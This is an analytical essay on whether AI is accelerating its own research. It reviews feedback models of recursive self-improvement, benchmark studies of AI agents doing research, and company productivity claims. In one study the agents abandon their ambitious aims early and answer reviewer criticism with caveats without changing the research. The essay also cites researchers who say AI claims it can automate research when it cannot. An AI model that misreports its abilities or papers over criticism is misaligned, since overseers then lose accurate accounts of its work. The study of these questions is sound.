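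The threshold depends on the return to research, so that margin is less secure than it looks. If the return were 1.9, the central estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8% and the loop would already be strong enough. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, though, and a twofold gain would mean only 4% a point. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If productivity had doubled over the last four points alone, the recent figure would be 19% a point.

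*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also explains how an acceleration could be real but limited. AI might improve quickly at narrow tasks with clear scores, such as making code run faster, and use those gains to make more, without getting much better at broader work that is harder to score. Or it might speed up only part of AI development, and progress would slow again once the other parts became the bottleneck. The paper calls this a growth spurt.

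The authors list what they would need from AI companies to do better:

- how fast the companies' own algorithms are improving
- how research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI researchers
- how much of the technical progress comes from AI

They found no public data at all on spending to run AI researchers.

### Why more AI researchers may not be enough

Tadepalli questions the simple model's assumption that enough weak researchers can match any strong one. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, meaning how much work a given number of chips can do on those tasks.

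Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly enough for growth to accelerate. If only efficiency improves, AI does more of the tasks it can already do, but progress is held back by how fast people can do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips is spread over more tasks, leaving less computing for each. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and whether growth accelerates depends on the lower one.

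The returns for efficiency are 1.07, because efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year and research staff by about 2.4. To measure capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and the spread of human completion times across 96 of METR's tasks. On these figures, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still requires people, so five doublings would leave about 1% of the original amount. This puts the returns for capability at 3.45, well above the threshold.

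Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Efficiency passed in 56% of the draws, capability in 85% and both in 49%. The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The results on efficiency are more informative. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the draws, and knowing its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

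The calculation leaves out compute for experiments, so it could make an explosion look too likely. It also assumes AI can outperform people at a task only by being more efficient, so it could understate the effect of an AI with superhuman judgement. The tasks METR uses may be a poor sample of AI research. Anthropic has divided its research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only totals. If it published the full list, Tadepalli could use a measurement instead of a guess.

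The two papers measure different things. The first estimates how much AI helps now and finds the loop too weak. The second estimates what would happen if recent rates of progress continued until people did very little of the research, and it gives the loop about an even chance of being strong enough. Both findings could be right, since a loop that is too weak this year could become strong enough later.

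### Fast progress without feedback

Rapid progress does not show that the loop is strong. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences defines a reproduction number, which has to exceed 1 before the loop can amplify its own gains:

reproduction number = (potential gain in research productivity × share that survives) / (rate at which progress gets harder)

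Suppose an improvement could make research 20% more productive, but human review and waiting for experiments remove half the benefit, leaving 10%. If the same improvement makes further progress 8% harder, the reproduction number is 10/8, or 1.25, and gains build on one another. If it makes further progress 15% harder, the number is 10/15, or 0.67, and the gains die away. More money or more chips would speed up progress in both cases without changing the reproduction number.

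For human enhancement, the share that survives has been close to zero, because little of the benefit reaches the people who look for enhancements. AI companies can raise this share by using each new model to help build the next. They also learn from one another. If two companies each had a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and gained another 0.4 from each other's, the number for the pair would be 1.1. The loop could sustain itself across the industry even though it would fade within either company alone. It could still stop later, once the remaining ideas became hard enough to find.

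### Three tests of AI as a researcher

All these models depend on how much of a researcher's work AI can do. Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal gives the most favourable answer so far. It tests experimental judgement on eight AI research problems:

1. The model under test reads the problem and describes an experiment in words.
2. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result.
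3. The model decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours on one high-end chip or 120 hours have passed.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, without AI help in planning or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt was the baseline. If that expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

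Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models, or how quickly they reach good results, has doubled about every three months. Final scores, regardless of how much computing a model used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

Models also had weaknesses that the scores do not show. Unlike the strongest experts, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check that an improvement was more than luck. None of 540 submissions from the models used a method whose main component was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so a lack of invention does not explain any difference between people and AI on these problems.

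Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026) describe the experiment in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Owen and Bye conclude that AI cannot yet automate AI research, though it will claim that it can.

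This comparison was demanding because researchers try many ideas and publish the ones that work, so the models were compared with a human success rather than a typical human project. Even so, 15% is far short of matching the human result.

The third test had no target score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

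The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas close to the authors' own, but abandoned these after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of changing the research. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the two questions.

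Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work. The original researchers had also spent months on their questions, and Kirgis and colleagues did not test what people could do in six days. A human team might have produced a weak paper too, though it probably would not have stopped early with most of its money unspent.

### What AI companies report

AI companies and their staff report much larger gains than these last two tests suggest. Most of the figures below come from sources collected by Chan and colleagues and in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

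| Measure | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their own productivity with Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times as high |
| Technical workers' estimates in a METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times as high |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times as many lines |
| Anthropic research work that AI did with only high-level supervision, March to August 2026 | From 1% to 26% |

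OpenAI also announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page system card, which describes the models and their safety tests, does not mention this. The Decoder reports that the amount of text OpenAI's AI models produced per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6.

Several of these figures measure activity rather than progress. Eight times as much code may not contain eight times as many useful ideas, especially now that code takes less effort to write. People can also badly misjudge their own speed. A METR trial in early 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

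Even an accurate speedup figure for a single task can exaggerate the effect on research as a whole. If AI made coding four times as fast and coding took half of a researcher's time, research would go only 1.6 times as fast. That is within the range of METR's survey, so a large gain in coding and a modest gain in research could both be real.

### Why the findings differ

The age of the models explains part of the disagreement. Kirgis and colleagues relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, which was only 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts on TasteVal. The later Opus 5.5 might do better on their questions, though better experimental judgement would not necessarily stop an agent from giving up too soon.

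The kind of task probably matters more. TasteVal gives models a problem that somebody else has chosen and a score after every attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scores from four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be chance, but it fits the other tests. Agents at the company Prime Intellect closed part of the gap to a human record in training a small language model, a task where progress is easy to measure, but they produced no fundamentally new method.

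This difference matters for the feedback model because research labour rises in proportion to software efficiency only if AI can do every necessary part of the work. If people still have to choose the questions and notice when a project has failed, extra AI researchers will mostly speed up the other parts. To show how much depends on judgement, Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecast, the AI Futures Model, which moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement in large, untidy projects improves as fast as it does on their eight problems.

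Better measurements are starting to appear. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how much its staff use AI agents, how researchers spend their time and how many experiments they run. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) goes further by randomly assigning people to different models. Everyone had eight hours of working time to speed up the same training script. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

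An experiment like this can measure how much a more capable model adds to research, a number that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lacks. At the threshold of 15% a point, a 1.8-fold gain corresponds to a gap of about four points on the capabilities index. If the two models are closer than that, the gain exceeds the threshold on this task. But speeding up a script is the sort of well-defined work that AI already does best, and the gain in open-ended research could be much smaller.
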